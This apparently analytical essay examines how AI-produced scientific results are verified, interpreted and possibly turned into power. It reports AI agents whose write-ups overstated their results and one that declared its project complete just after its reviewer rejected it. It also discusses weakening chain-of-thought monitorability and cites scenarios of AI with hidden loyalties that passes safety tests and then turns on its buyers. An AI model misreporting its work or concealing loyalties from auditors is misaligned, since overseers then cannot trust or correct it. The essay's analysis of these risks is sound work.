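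Mathematicians often object that a proof this long has no readable structure. Claude's own assessment, included in Anthropic's account of the Fermat proof, supports this complaint. About two in five of the theorem statements in the proof files repeat a statement from another file word for word, and one basic lemma appears in more than 300 files. Anthropic removed the agents' comments before publishing because they mixed mathematics with bookkeeping. The proof is also fragile, as 26% of the proof files changed when the team moved it to a newer version of Lean.

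People need structure to know where to look for mistakes in a long argument. An expert reader looks for the hard step, asks how the author got past it, and skims the routine parts.

The kernel checks every step of a proof, so no one has to identify the hard ones. Repeating a lemma 300 times makes a proof longer but doesn't make the lemma false. Mathematicians had already checked a proof this way before AI agents wrote them. Lean (2026) recounts how Johan Commelin's team verified a difficult theorem by Peter Scholze without fully understanding it, when Scholze himself had lingering doubts about his proof.

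The reply is convincing for Fermat's theorem because the final statement uses only definitions from Mathlib, Lean's main library, which human experts have reviewed. Strange definitions in the middle of the proof can't change what that statement means. For the classification, the reply covers the proof, but somebody still has to read the 5,600 lines of definitions. Readers who want to know why a theorem is true, not only whether it is, will still miss the structure.

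### What it costs to check other results

Most scientific results have no formal proof. *AutoResearch AI* (2026), a survey of research automation, finds such automation most credible in fields where results are "structured, executable, and rapidly verifiable". In other fields, results are much harder for outsiders to check.

| Kind of result | Real case | Approximate cost of checking |
|---|---|---|
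| Short certificate | Counterexample to Euler's conjecture | A few minutes with a calculator |
| Formal proof | Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem | Six hours on a rented machine, $30–60 |
| Prediction | A protein shape from AlphaFold 2 | Months of laboratory work, about $100,000 |
| Clinical claim | Rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring | Years, and about $19 million for a typical late-stage trial |
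| Judgement about research | Which of two safety proposals is better | Experts' time, with no certain answer |

A short certificate is evidence that settles a question and is easy to check, however hard it was to find. In 1769 Leonhard Euler conjectured that four fifth powers can never add up to another fifth power. In 1966 Leon Lander and Thomas Parkin used a computer to find that 27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵. Anyone can check this sum without knowing anything about the computer. Claude's counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture is also a short certificate, although the algebra takes more work.

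Outsiders can test an AI's predictions without seeing the model if somebody does the experiment. In a contest called CASP, teams predict the shapes of proteins from their amino acid sequences, and the organisers choose proteins whose shapes laboratories have worked out but not published. AlphaFold 2 got a median accuracy score of about 92 out of 100 in 2020, before Google DeepMind had released its code. This was strong evidence because the company couldn't have looked up the answers. The test was possible only because laboratories had already worked out each shape, at a cost often put at about $100,000 per protein.

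Clinical claims take longer and cost more to check. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the biological target for the drug rentosertib and design the molecule. The company tested it on 71 patients with a fatal lung-scarring disease and published the results in Nature Medicine in June 2025. Over 12 weeks, lung capacity rose by an average of 98 millilitres in patients who took 60 milligrams once a day, and fell by an average of 20 millilitres in those on a placebo. The result is encouraging, but the trial was too small and short to show whether the drug works. Thomas Moore and colleagues estimated in 2018 that the median trial supporting a new American drug approval cost $19 million. Few outsiders could afford to repeat such a trial, so most depend on data that the drug's owner collected, although regulators can inspect it.

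### Can AI judge research?

So far, the evidence suggests that AI systems are much better at doing technical work than at judging it. If they were good judges of research, an outsider could use a rival company's model as a cheap referee. AI systems would also need less help from people in choosing projects and deciding when to abandon them.

Epoch AI tested whether AI agents could invent a training method as good as one people had recently found, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Owen and Bye (2026) report in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that the agents ran experiments using thousands of dollars' worth of computing. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Neither had seen the human method. Two newer models that already knew of it did better, but didn't fully solve the task.

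The models' write-ups also overstated their results. Someone who had only the write-ups might have had to spend thousands of dollars rerunning the experiments to discover this. The study covers just one invention, so the 15% isn't a reliable measure of how much AI research a model can do. But the overstatement is a good reason not to accept an AI's account of its own work as a check on that work.

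Kirgis and colleagues tested AI agents on whole research projects in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave the agents the central questions of two papers that were not yet public and asked the papers' authors to judge the results. The agents did all the engineering, but the authors rejected both pieces of work. R&D World reports that one agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the work again. The agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol spent its entire $3,000 budget in just over two days and couldn't use the remaining 100 hours or so.

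The authors may have judged the results harshly because they had their own papers to compare with. The harness may also have been at fault. Before the experiment, two-thirds of the coauthors surveyed thought it might explain a failed run. But when the team repeated one experiment in OpenAI's Codex with a stronger version of the model, nearly all the same failures occurred. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* lists a lack of creativity and judgement among the agents' current limitations. The researchers think better training or harnesses might overcome these limitations.

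Baig, Joren and Benton tested judgement on its own in *TASTE* (August 2026). They showed models 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals and asked which proposal in each pair was better. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. Guessing would give 50%. In a rerun that Sarah Wang reported in November, two newer models scored near chance, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

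Even the 60% may have been partly luck. It amounts to about 55 of 92 pairs, and coin tosses would match the experts on at least that many about 4% of the time. The best of several sets of coin tosses would do so more often. The test also measures agreement with experts, who could be wrong about which proposal would turn out better. But it gives no reason to think a model could replace a human referee in this field.

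This could change quickly. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report for the evaluator METR that public models are getting better at the skills AI research needs and are becoming harder to measure. Judgement may improve too, but the November scores on TASTE don't show this yet.

### When outsiders have to take the maker's word

Outsiders can check a published proof, counterexample or prediction even if the model that produced it is secret, but they can't check the company's account of how the model found it. Lean can confirm OpenAI's Navier–Stokes theorem, for example, but the proof doesn't record whether the agents saw Buckmaster's drafts, how much the staff helped, or how many other attempts failed, so outsiders have to rely on OpenAI for that information.

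Outsiders also have to trust the maker when it withholds what they need to test a result. Isomorphic Labs has not published the code of its latest drug-design system, so other scientists can't test its reported accuracy on molecules they choose. A company could announce clinical trial results in a press release that leaves out the patients who dropped out. Nobody outside the company could correct the figures until a regulator or journal got the data.

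Claims about the quality of research are the hardest to check. If a company says its AI chose the most promising of a thousand research ideas, an outsider would need to see all thousand and find experts to compare them. The experts might disagree, and finding out who was right could take years of work on the rejected ideas.

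## Could a small group control what AI results are taken to mean?

After outsiders have checked a result, somebody still has to explain it. People who fear a priesthood think that only a few will be able to do so. Their argument has five premises:

1. AI systems will produce important results that few people can follow.
2. Checking that a result is correct doesn't settle what it implies.
3. Only some people can put further questions to the system that produced it.
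4. Everyone else has to act on the account that these people give.
5. A slanted or mistaken account is hard to detect.

If all five hold, the people who can question the system will have interpretive power over everyone else.

Suppose an AI company's model predicts which road bridges will have to close within five years, and old inspection records confirm that its predictions are good. The company's engineers say the model has learned to spot wear in the bearings, the pads that a bridge deck rests on. A county that believes them spends its repair budget on new bearings. But the model may have been responding to heavy lorry traffic, which damages the whole bridge. The county would then have wasted much of its money and might not find out for years, even if the engineers had been honest.

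### How well people follow machine discoveries

Understanding a result takes more than reading it. *Philosophy of Autonomous Science* (Krenn and Champion, 2026) uses a definition from the philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks: people understand something when they have a theory whose typical consequences they can recognise without an exact calculation. For example, a cook who understands heat knows without calculating that a thin steak needs less time than a thick one.

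Mario Krenn, a physicist at the University of Tübingen, has spent about a decade using computer programs to design physics experiments. One program found a new way to entangle photons, which means linking the properties of separate particles of light, and Krenn's group published it in 2017. He says understanding why such a design works usually takes weeks. The group later wrote a program called Theseus, which draws each solution as a simplified graph that physicists could usually understand immediately. In one case they saw the underlying structure and extended it to a more complicated kind of entanglement that the program hadn't been asked about.

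They had less luck understanding AI's designs for gravitational-wave detectors, which measure tiny ripples in space. Hundreds of researchers had developed the existing designs over 20 to 30 years. Krenn, working with Yehonathan Drori and Rana Adhikari, used AI to find more than a dozen designs that should, in theory, be more sensitive. Anyone with the right software can confirm the calculations. But after studying the designs for half a year, the physicists still couldn't see the main idea behind them. They could run their own program as often as they liked, so lack of access wasn't the problem.

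*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) tested whether experts could learn new ideas from AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind system that taught itself chess and plays far better than any human. The researchers searched its neural network for patterns of activity associated with particular plans. They kept the patterns that held information missing from human games and that a second AI system could learn from examples. They turned these into chess puzzles.

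Four grandmasters first tried the puzzles without help, then studied AlphaZero's calculations for the same puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same ideas. The counts below are inferred from the researchers' percentage scores and the number of puzzles in each phase.

| Grandmaster | Before studying AlphaZero's calculations | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% (0 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) |
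| 2 | 33% (4 of 12) | 58% (7 of 12) |
| 3 | 25% (3 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) |
| 4 | 38% (6 of 16) | 44% (7 of 16) |

Together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. This is encouraging, but the fourth player improved by only one puzzle. No comparison group practised without AlphaZero's calculations, and the later puzzles may have been easier. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the move AlphaZero would have played. Grandmasters sometimes mentioned that move in their notes and then chose another, so the scores may understate what they learned. The teaching seems to have failed in one case, where the idea was to gain space on the board even if it meant giving up a pawn. A player who had found AlphaZero's move in an early puzzle missed it in a later one.

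The pupils were also among the best chess players in the world, and the researchers had filtered out ideas that looked hard to teach. The study is therefore good evidence that top experts can learn some machine discoveries, but very little evidence about whether other people can.

The Harvard physicist Matthew Schwartz thinks that human understanding of AI will fade and that science can do without that understanding. His example in *Should artificial intelligence be interpretable to humans?* (Schwartz, 2022) is from particle physics, where neural networks are better than traditional methods at recognising the debris of a particle called the top quark. Physicists can extract a few simple measurements from such a network, but the network always does better than those measurements alone. Schwartz expects the unexplained part to grow, partly because AI models have been gaining parameters much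 faster than animals' brains gained connections during evolution. That comparison is weak evidence of what people will be able to follow, but the top quark case shows that an explanation simple enough for people can be accurate and still leave out what makes the machine better.

### What a correct result leaves open

In October 2026, Claude helped overturn two basic assumptions in computer science. One concerned 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The textbook method takes about n² steps for a list of n numbers, and many computer scientists assumed no method could do much better. The other assumption was that finding the shortest route between every pair of points in a network of n points requires about n³ steps. Researchers in fine-grained complexity had used these assumptions to argue that many other problems were hard too.

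*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) shows that both assumptions are false. Claude discovered the algorithm, and a note by Vassilevska Williams describes the model as internal. The two computer scientists, at Columbia and MIT, then worked to understand, simplify and extend the algorithm. They deliberately left out slightly faster versions that were much more complicated. They also explained the earlier work the algorithm builds on, mainly papers by Arnold Schönhage and Don Coppersmith from the early 1980s, so that readers outside the field could follow. Claude had found a new use for existing human ideas, which probably made its discovery much easier to understand than the detector designs.

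Claude also verified the main results in Lean, but a Lean proof can't show what the discovery means. The number of steps for 3SUM falls from n² to n^1.9992. For a list of a million numbers, that is about 1% fewer steps, before counting the algorithm's enormous fixed overhead. Someone who read that AI had found a faster way to compute shortest routes might wrongly expect better satellite navigation.

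Experts could disagree about what the discovery means for fine-grained complexity. Alman and Vassilevska Williams call it "a great success" for the field, while a critic might say that the field has lost its foundations. The field mainly produces reductions, which are methods for turning one problem into another. Researchers had used them to argue that if 3SUM is hard, other problems must be hard as well. The same reductions now turn one fast algorithm into faster algorithms for many problems. Calling this a success is reasonable, but Vassilevska Williams helped to build the field and has an interest in its reputation. Readers don't have to rely on her judgment, because the paper contains everything a critic would need to argue the opposite.

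The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture is about how much quantum computers can speed up a calculation. Aaronson, in *The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2008-2019)*, reported that two mathematicians, Nathan Keller and Ohad Klein, had announced a proof. The 19-page proof looked clear but didn't settle the question. In November 2026, a start-up called Physical Superintelligence proved the conjecture with a non-public Anthropic model. According to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups*, the theorem means that on most random inputs, a quantum computer can't answer a yes-or-no question about data with exponentially fewer reads of that data than an ordinary computer needs.

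An investor could easily conclude from this, wrongly, that quantum computers are useless. The best-known quantum method, which factors large numbers, exploits a regular pattern that random data lack. Aaronson wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (November 2026) that human experts had gone through the proof and understood it, so people outside the start-up can correct the investor.

The argument for a priesthood assumes that checking a result doesn't settle its implications, and in both cases it didn't. But independent specialists could work out the implications, at least once they had a written proof.

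### Who can question the system

The county in the bridge example could probably settle its question in an afternoon if it had access to the model. An engineer could invent pairs of bridges with identical bearings but different traffic, then check which ones the model predicted would close. Without access, the county has only the company's account. This difference in access gives insiders a real advantage when a model produces only predictions.

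Access to a model's inner workings matters less when the model produces a theory or a proof. *A Moonshot for AI Oracles in the Sciences* (Kaiser, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses "oracle" for a system that only makes accurate predictions, such as AlphaFold 2, which offers no theory of how proteins fold. If a system instead writes a mathematical theory in concepts that scientists share, they can understand the theory without knowing how the system works inside. Kaiser and colleagues point out that scientists don't have to submit measurements of their brain activity when they publish a theory.

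One example is OpenAI's proof that nonsofic groups exist, which bridged a gap between two papers by Gábor Kun and Andreas Thom. The Washington Post's *This may be the first academic profession* reports that the pair quickly published a follow-up that simplified the result and built on it. They published it in August, when the model was still internal. Thom said that the AI had solved the problem cleverly, but the new concepts had "emerged, again, as part of the engagement of humans with the proof".

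Insiders can see the working that a model writes out before it answers, which a published proof doesn't include. Developers can search this working for the moment when a key idea appeared. But models now need less of it. The UK government's AI Security Institute warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. The Chinese news site ifeng reports that in the tests, without writing any working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong contest student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes.

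OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links this ability to better pretraining, the stage at which a model learns to predict text, so it will probably keep growing. Contest problems are much smaller than research problems, though, and OpenAI's agents still wrote a great deal while working on Navier–Stokes. But if future models make more discoveries without writing anything down, their owners will have less of a record to consult, which would shrink the insiders' advantage without helping anyone else.

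### Taking an expert's word

Epistemic dependence means believing something because someone else has the reasons for it, without having those reasons oneself. The philosopher John Hardwig introduced the idea in a 1985 paper, *Epistemic Dependence*. One of his examples was an article by 99 physicists who had measured how long a type of particle lasts before it decays. None of them had the time or knowledge to do the whole experiment alone, so each relied on colleagues for most of the evidence. If knowing something required having all the evidence for it, none of the physicists would have known their own result.

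Hardwig concluded that it is often more rational to defer to an expert than to think for oneself. A patient who rejects every diagnosis they can't confirm personally will probably make worse decisions than one who trusts a good doctor. It is therefore not alarming in itself that most people would have to rely on someone else's account of an AI result.

But Hardwig's argument applies when somebody has the reasons. Each part of the particle experiment had a physicist who could defend it. No one can yet explain why Krenn's detector designs work, although anyone can check that they should. If a company announced an explanation for a result like that, it might be guessing, and owning the model wouldn't be a reason to defer to its guess.

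People can also act without any explanation. A laboratory could build one of the new detectors and measure its sensitivity, just as doctors prescribe metformin because trials have shown that it works. The predictions would be enough for the county if it only wanted to know which bridges to inspect first. But to prevent the closures, it has to know what causes them, and for that it depends on an interpreter.

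### How a novice can choose between experts

Suppose the county hires two consultants, and one blames the bearings while the other blames the traffic. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman listed five kinds of evidence that a novice can use to choose between disagreeing experts without becoming one. All five can help, but they are much less useful if both consultants got their opinions from the same AI model.

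| What the novice can look at | What goes wrong if all the experts rely on one model |
|---|---|
| How well each expert answers the other's arguments | The model may have written the answers, so they show its skill at arguing |
| How many other experts agree | They are repeating a single source |
| Credentials, and what other experts think of them | These show that a person is qualified, but not that the model is right |
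| Interests and biases | The experts may have nothing to gain, but the model's owner might |
| Track record | Still useful, if somebody has recorded how the model's past claims turned out |

If experts all rely on the same AI model, counting how many agree is the test that fails most clearly. Goldman noted that a thousand followers who believe whatever their guru tells them add nothing to the guru's opinion. Suppose a county asks three consultants a yes-or-no question, starting with no idea of the answer, and each consultant is right 80% of the time. If they work independently and agree, the odds that they are right are 4 × 4 × 4 to 1, or about 98%. If all three pass on what one model told them, and the model is right 80% of the time, the county should be no more than 80% sure.

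The county also loses a warning sign. Independent experts who have made mistakes tend to disagree with each other, and the novice can take that disagreement as a reason to be careful. Experts who use the same model may agree even when they are all wrong.

Track records remain the most reliable check. In Goldman's example, a novice who can't follow the astronomy behind an eclipse prediction can still look up at the right time and see whether the eclipse happens. But many accounts of AI results won't be tested this way for years. The county could get an answer sooner by replacing the bearings on a randomly chosen half of its bridges and comparing how the two halves wear.

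Experts currently rely on more than one model. OpenAI and Anthropic have models of similar strength and good reasons to point out each other's mistakes. A small group is more likely to control how results are interpreted if one company has an internal model that no competitor can match, or if everybody in a small field uses the same specialised tool.

A novice may also stop looking for problems too soon. Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, review experiments on people who overestimate their understanding. In one, online participants who learned that scientists understood a phenomenon well said they understood it better themselves, although nobody had explained it to them. In other studies, people who searched the internet for explanations, or answered test questions with an AI's help, overestimated their own knowledge.

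Messeri, an anthropologist, and Crockett, a psychologist, think scientists who use AI are vulnerable to three such illusions. A researcher whose model predicts something with 97% accuracy may believe they know why it happens. Researchers may also think they are exploring every possible hypothesis when they are exploring only those that AI tools can test. They may also think a tool is neutral when it reflects the viewpoints of its developers and those in its training data. The experiments support the first illusion much better than the other two, which Messeri and Crockett present mainly as a forecast.

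### Owners, specialists and explaining machines

Three kinds of interpreter could have the power the argument describes. A model's owners can query the model when nobody else can, and they usually speak first. When an AI company announces a discovery, reporters often have no other source, and corrections from specialists may attract less attention. A company can also decide which outsiders see a result before the public does. Nothing suggests that Anthropic hoped for flattery in the 3SUM case, but another company could show its results first to the critics who favour it most.

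But owners have an interest in making their results sound important, so careful readers will discount their claims. Owners may also understand the results little better than anyone else. Krenn's experience with the detectors shows that people can control a system completely and still fail to understand what it found.

Credentialed specialists have more of the knowledge needed to interpret results. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches without success before they saw Claude's algorithm, so few people could have been better prepared to explain it. Any one result may have only a handful of such experts, which gives each of them some power over how the rest of the world understands it.

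Specialists have limited power over how results are interpreted because they can contradict each other in public, but this check works only while enough of them are independent of the AI companies. The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman received one of his field's highest honours in July 2026 and used the ceremony to announce that he was joining OpenAI to work on AI safety. That may be an excellent use of his talents, but if many leading specialists made similar moves, outsiders would find it harder to get a disinterested second opinion.

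AI systems that explain results to anyone are the third kind of interpreter, and potentially the most powerful.

### Would cheap explanations end the priesthood?

At its public price, Astra can write a 10,000-word explanation for less than a dollar, though having it read a long proof first would cost extra. Readers can ask for the explanation in Portuguese or with more examples, and ask as many follow-up questions as they like. This could make them less dependent on a small group to interpret results, just as a patient and nearly free translator would have made medieval villagers much less dependent on the clergy.

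Any capable model can read and explain a published proof, even if a different system discovered it, so a company can't control the explanation by keeping its best model internal. Readers who suspect a slant can ask a competitor's model the same question.

A good teacher can also make trust unnecessary. Krenn and Champion propose a "Teacher AI" that would draw diagrams, find new examples and set exercises to test its students. By their definition, a student who understands a theory can predict what will happen in a new case. An engineer taught this way why bridges close could predict whether an unfamiliar bridge would close, then check the prediction. If the AI had taught them something false, they would have a good chance of finding out.

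This is the most persuasive objection to the argument for a priesthood, but it depends on models being good at explaining. So far they seem much better at finding proofs. Melanie Matchett Wood of Harvard, who helped write a human version of OpenAI's disproof of the Erdős distance conjecture, told The Washington Post in August that the top models explain the easy parts of an argument at length and rush through the hard parts. Readers are least able to spot mistakes in the hard parts. M. Levent Doğan asks on Proofs and Prompts why anyone should assume that AI will become extremely good at proving theorems but stay poor at the rest of mathematics. Models may well become good teachers too, and Wood made her remark before Astra went on public sale.

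Better explanations would strengthen another objection, that power passes to whoever trains the explainer. Messeri and Crockett point out that building an AI tool involves dozens or even hundreds of decisions about data and training. These decisions, which users don't see, can give the tool its makers' values. Carter expects the translation layer to become the main way people understand the frontier of knowledge. Whoever controlled it could influence what nearly everyone believed about new discoveries.

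A biased AI model that explains scientific results could mislead everyone who uses it in the same direction. The bias needn't be deliberate. For example, if a company trains its model to sound confident because customers like that, the model might present a disputed explanation as settled, and millions of readers would hear only one side.

Competition reduces this danger because readers can compare models from different companies. But companies train their models on much of the same text, so agreement between models is weaker evidence than agreement between people who worked separately. Readers also have to want a second opinion, and the experiments on illusions of understanding suggest that a clear explanation may make them feel they don't need one.

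Cheap explanations therefore threaten the specialists' power more than the owners'. They will probably help most in mathematics, where readers can check many of the steps themselves. They will help less with questions in which the explainer's maker has a stake. If someone asks a company's model to explain a study of whether that company's products are safe, a low price won't make the answer more trustworthy.

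### A village of interpreters

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks mathematicians worry too much about proofs they can't fully follow. Nguyen argued, in a reply to the Fields medallists on Proofs and Prompts, that it "may take a village of mathematicians" to interpret what an AI system produces. That is already true of some human proofs, such as the classification of finite simple groups. Mathematicians routinely use theorems they don't fully understand, because no one has time to study everything in depth. Nguyen thinks AI could help by forcing them to decide what is worth understanding.

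Standards of understanding change. Two decades ago, some astronomers didn't regard work that relied heavily on computer simulations as real theory, according to *What Understanding Means in AI-Laden Astronomy* (Ting, Curtis-Trudel and Yao, 2026). Astronomers now accept simulations as a normal part of their knowledge but still compare them with observations. Ting and colleagues say that understanding comes in degrees and depends on its purpose. For example, a pilot and an aircraft designer both understand planes but need to know different things.

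Nguyen also compares unaided problem-solving to finding one's longitude at sea, a difficult skill that satellite navigation has made unnecessary. This comparison is less convincing, because drivers soon notice when their satellite navigation has taken them to the wrong place, while a county with a wrong explanation of why its bridges close may have nothing to alert it to the error.

In August 2026 Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto gave a talk called "The End of Mathematics" at a meeting of about 40 people in OpenAI's offices. He worries about a possible world in which "human expertise in mathematics is totally lost" because AI systems produce so much advanced research that there is little reason to keep human experts. Litt considers this worst case unlikely but thinks mathematicians need to act.

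The mathematician David Bessis asks what will motivate other people "to sort out the mess" if someone can announce a major result in a casual post online. Alman, Vassilevska Williams, Kun and Thom needed years of training to do their work on AI results. Universities paid for that training largely because they wanted people who could prove new theorems. If universities no longer need people to do that, they may not pay to train people who only explain results.

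Nguyen and Litt could both be right. A community can interpret more than any one person could, but only if new people keep joining it. The classification of finite simple groups, Nguyen's own example, nearly lost its community before AI was involved. Scientific American reported in 2015 that a few ageing mathematicians, including Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, were racing to write a clearer version of the proof before everyone who understood it was gone. When Axiom found a serious gap in the published argument in 2026, Lyons and Solomon were still there to help repair it.

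Lean will still accept the proof after the human experts who understand it are gone. But a student who wanted to know why the theorem is true might then have only AI systems to ask, and no human expert who could judge the answer.

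## Could control over discoveries become lasting power?

A company that explains AI's results to everyone else has influence, but it can't tax people or send soldiers to their homes. To turn a scientific lead into that kind of power, it would have to use a discovery before others had it to gain something that outlasted the lead. For example, a farmer who works out that a drought is coming a few weeks before the neighbours do could buy the valley's only spring, and would still own it after they found out.

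### From a discovery to power

Wealth is the most familiar route to lasting power. Past innovators kept only about 2% of the value of their innovations, so royalties would be a slow way to become powerful. But investors pay in advance for profits they expect. Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026, according to a caption in Ben-Sasson's *Will AI really defeat cryptography?* (2026). A company can spend investors' money on computers, land and political influence even if the expected profits never arrive.

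A discovery can also give its owner a military advantage. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) considers a nuclear-armed state that develops a truly effective missile defence. That state could attack without fearing retaliation, and a rival that foresaw this might attack first.

An AI company with a lead could extend it by using its strong models to help build their successors. However, such models weren't yet very good at this in Epoch AI's October test.

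Finally, a government can come to depend on one company's advice. The National Security Agency (NSA), the US government's main eavesdropping and code-breaking agency, is the only federal agency with the skills and staff to probe the top models for dangers, according to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026). A health or transport department would have to accept much of the advice from a company's model without being able to check it, even advice on whether to regulate AI companies.

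### What the arguments assume

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let one person or a small group seize control of a democracy. Coups have always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, but AI systems could do those people's jobs and obey a single leader. The builders of such systems could also build secret loyalties into them, so that military robots pass their safety tests and later turn against the government that bought them. Or a few senior people could keep for themselves an AI better than any human at hacking, persuasion, strategy and designing weapons.

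*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people in general could lose power without anyone seizing it. It argues that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they need people's work. About 60% of US national income pays for labour, and consumer spending, which depends heavily on wages, makes up about 70% of the economy. If AI did the work instead, companies would have less reason to make what ordinary people want. A state funded by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to represent its citizens. Companies could also use their new wealth to influence laws and public opinion, making the change harder to resist.

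This could happen even if companies published every discovery at once. Free access might make it happen sooner by helping more firms replace their workers. But it isn't inevitable. Norway has remained a democracy despite its enormous oil revenues, although its democracy was already stable when it found the oil. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI.

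Of the arguments that AI could lead to lasting power, MacAskill and Moorhouse's depends most on discoveries. They think AI is likely to bring a century of technological progress in a decade, and that whoever leads during that decade could make a temporary advantage permanent. A leading company or country could buy up rare minerals and sites for power stations, file patents on an unprecedented scale, or shape regulations before others saw what was at stake.

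They use a toy model to show how a small lead could grow. A leader and a rival follow the same growth path, with the leader always one unit of time ahead. Under ordinary exponential growth, eᵗ, the leader's economy is always about 2.7 times as large as the rival's. If growth itself keeps accelerating, as in e^(t²), the ratio becomes:

e^((t+1)²) ÷ e^(t²) = e^(2t+1)

At t = 1 the leader's economy is about 20 times as large as the rival's, and at t = 2 about 150 times, even though the rival is no further behind in time. This ratio depends heavily on the length of the lead. If the leader were only a quarter of a unit ahead, its economy at t = 2 would be 2.9 times as large.

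| Argument | Source of power | Does it need control over discoveries? |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar | AI replaces soldiers and officials | No, only command of the AI systems |
| Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar | AI with hidden loyalties | Partly, since its builders must know how to fool the auditors |
| Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar | Exclusive access to superhuman AI | Yes |
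| MacAskill and Moorhouse | A leader secures scarce resources first | Yes, until it has secured them |
| Kulveit and colleagues | AI replaces human work | No |

### Code-breaking in 2026

Code-breaking is a good test of these arguments because a mathematical discovery could give its owner power almost at once, without a factory or a clinical trial. Public-key cryptography, which protects most internet traffic, relies on calculations that are easy to do but hard to reverse. Multiplying 1,009 by 1,013 on paper to get 1,022,117 is easy, but finding the two factors from that answer takes far longer. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long. Someone who secretly found a fast way to reverse the calculation could read other people's messages and forge their signatures until the victims switched to another method.

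In July, Anthropic was still publishing its code-breaking results. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. It also describes a new way to attack a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected any system in use.

The companies have been more secretive about their later findings. According to VandeHei, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government they were progressing much faster than expected on mathematics that could help unlock encryption. They had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

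In Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), Reuters reported on 7 December that all three companies had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. VandeHei found it unclear whether every company had complied, but one of Reuters' anonymous sources said Anthropic had been in a "holding pattern" since October. The NSA is also considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive work and let the agency see significant findings first. Some foreign cryptographers could then lose access to their own research. Reuters could not determine whether the rules would be binding.

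In a joint statement on 5 December that announced no pause, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the government, restricted access to the findings, and are withholding their methods and exact dates. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat and did not affect the official post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics. Both plan to finish moving their own systems to these standards in the first half of 2027.

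Shafi Goldwasser, who received the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing research. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries, because nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser has a commercial interest in the subject because she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument doesn't depend on that interest. The security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters, "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math."

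Even a temporary pause could help if it gave people time to replace vulnerable encryption. In July, Willison (2026) quoted the cryptographer Matthew Green, who thought AI was getting good at code-breaking at the best possible time because the world was already replacing its older public-key methods.

Reuters mentions estimates that Chinese models are 90 days behind American ones. If Anthropic had found the weaknesses by October, Chinese developers could find them around the new year, months before Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish changing their own systems. A pause also stops the companies from testing the replacements, and such testing is how Anthropic found the problem with HAWK. Withholding the attacks seems sensible, but stopping the search for new weaknesses seems much harder to justify.

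### How long secret leads have lasted

Public-key cryptography began as a secret. In 1970 James Ellis of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, showed that two people could in principle exchange secret messages without first sharing a key. His colleagues Clifford Cocks and Malcolm Williamson soon found practical methods. GCHQ kept the work secret until 1997, but academics in the United States had rediscovered all of it by 1977.

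| Discovery | In secret | In public | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption without a shared key is possible | Ellis, 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 | 6 years |
| A method based on prime numbers | Cocks, 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, 1977 | 4 years |
| A way to agree on a key in public | Williamson, 1974 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 | 2 years |
| Differential cryptanalysis, a code-breaking technique | IBM, 1974 | Biham and Shamir, 1990 | 16 years |

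GCHQ kept its methods secret for 27 years, but its lead lasted only two to six years. It also gained little from that lead because it considered the methods impractical on the computers of the time.

IBM's lead lasted much longer. Its researchers knew about differential cryptanalysis when they designed DES, a cipher that became a US government standard. Don Coppersmith, one of the designers, explained in 1994 that they had kept quiet after discussions with the NSA, because publishing the technique would have weakened America's advantage over other countries. The agency's request in 2026 therefore has a precedent in which secrecy worked for 16 years.

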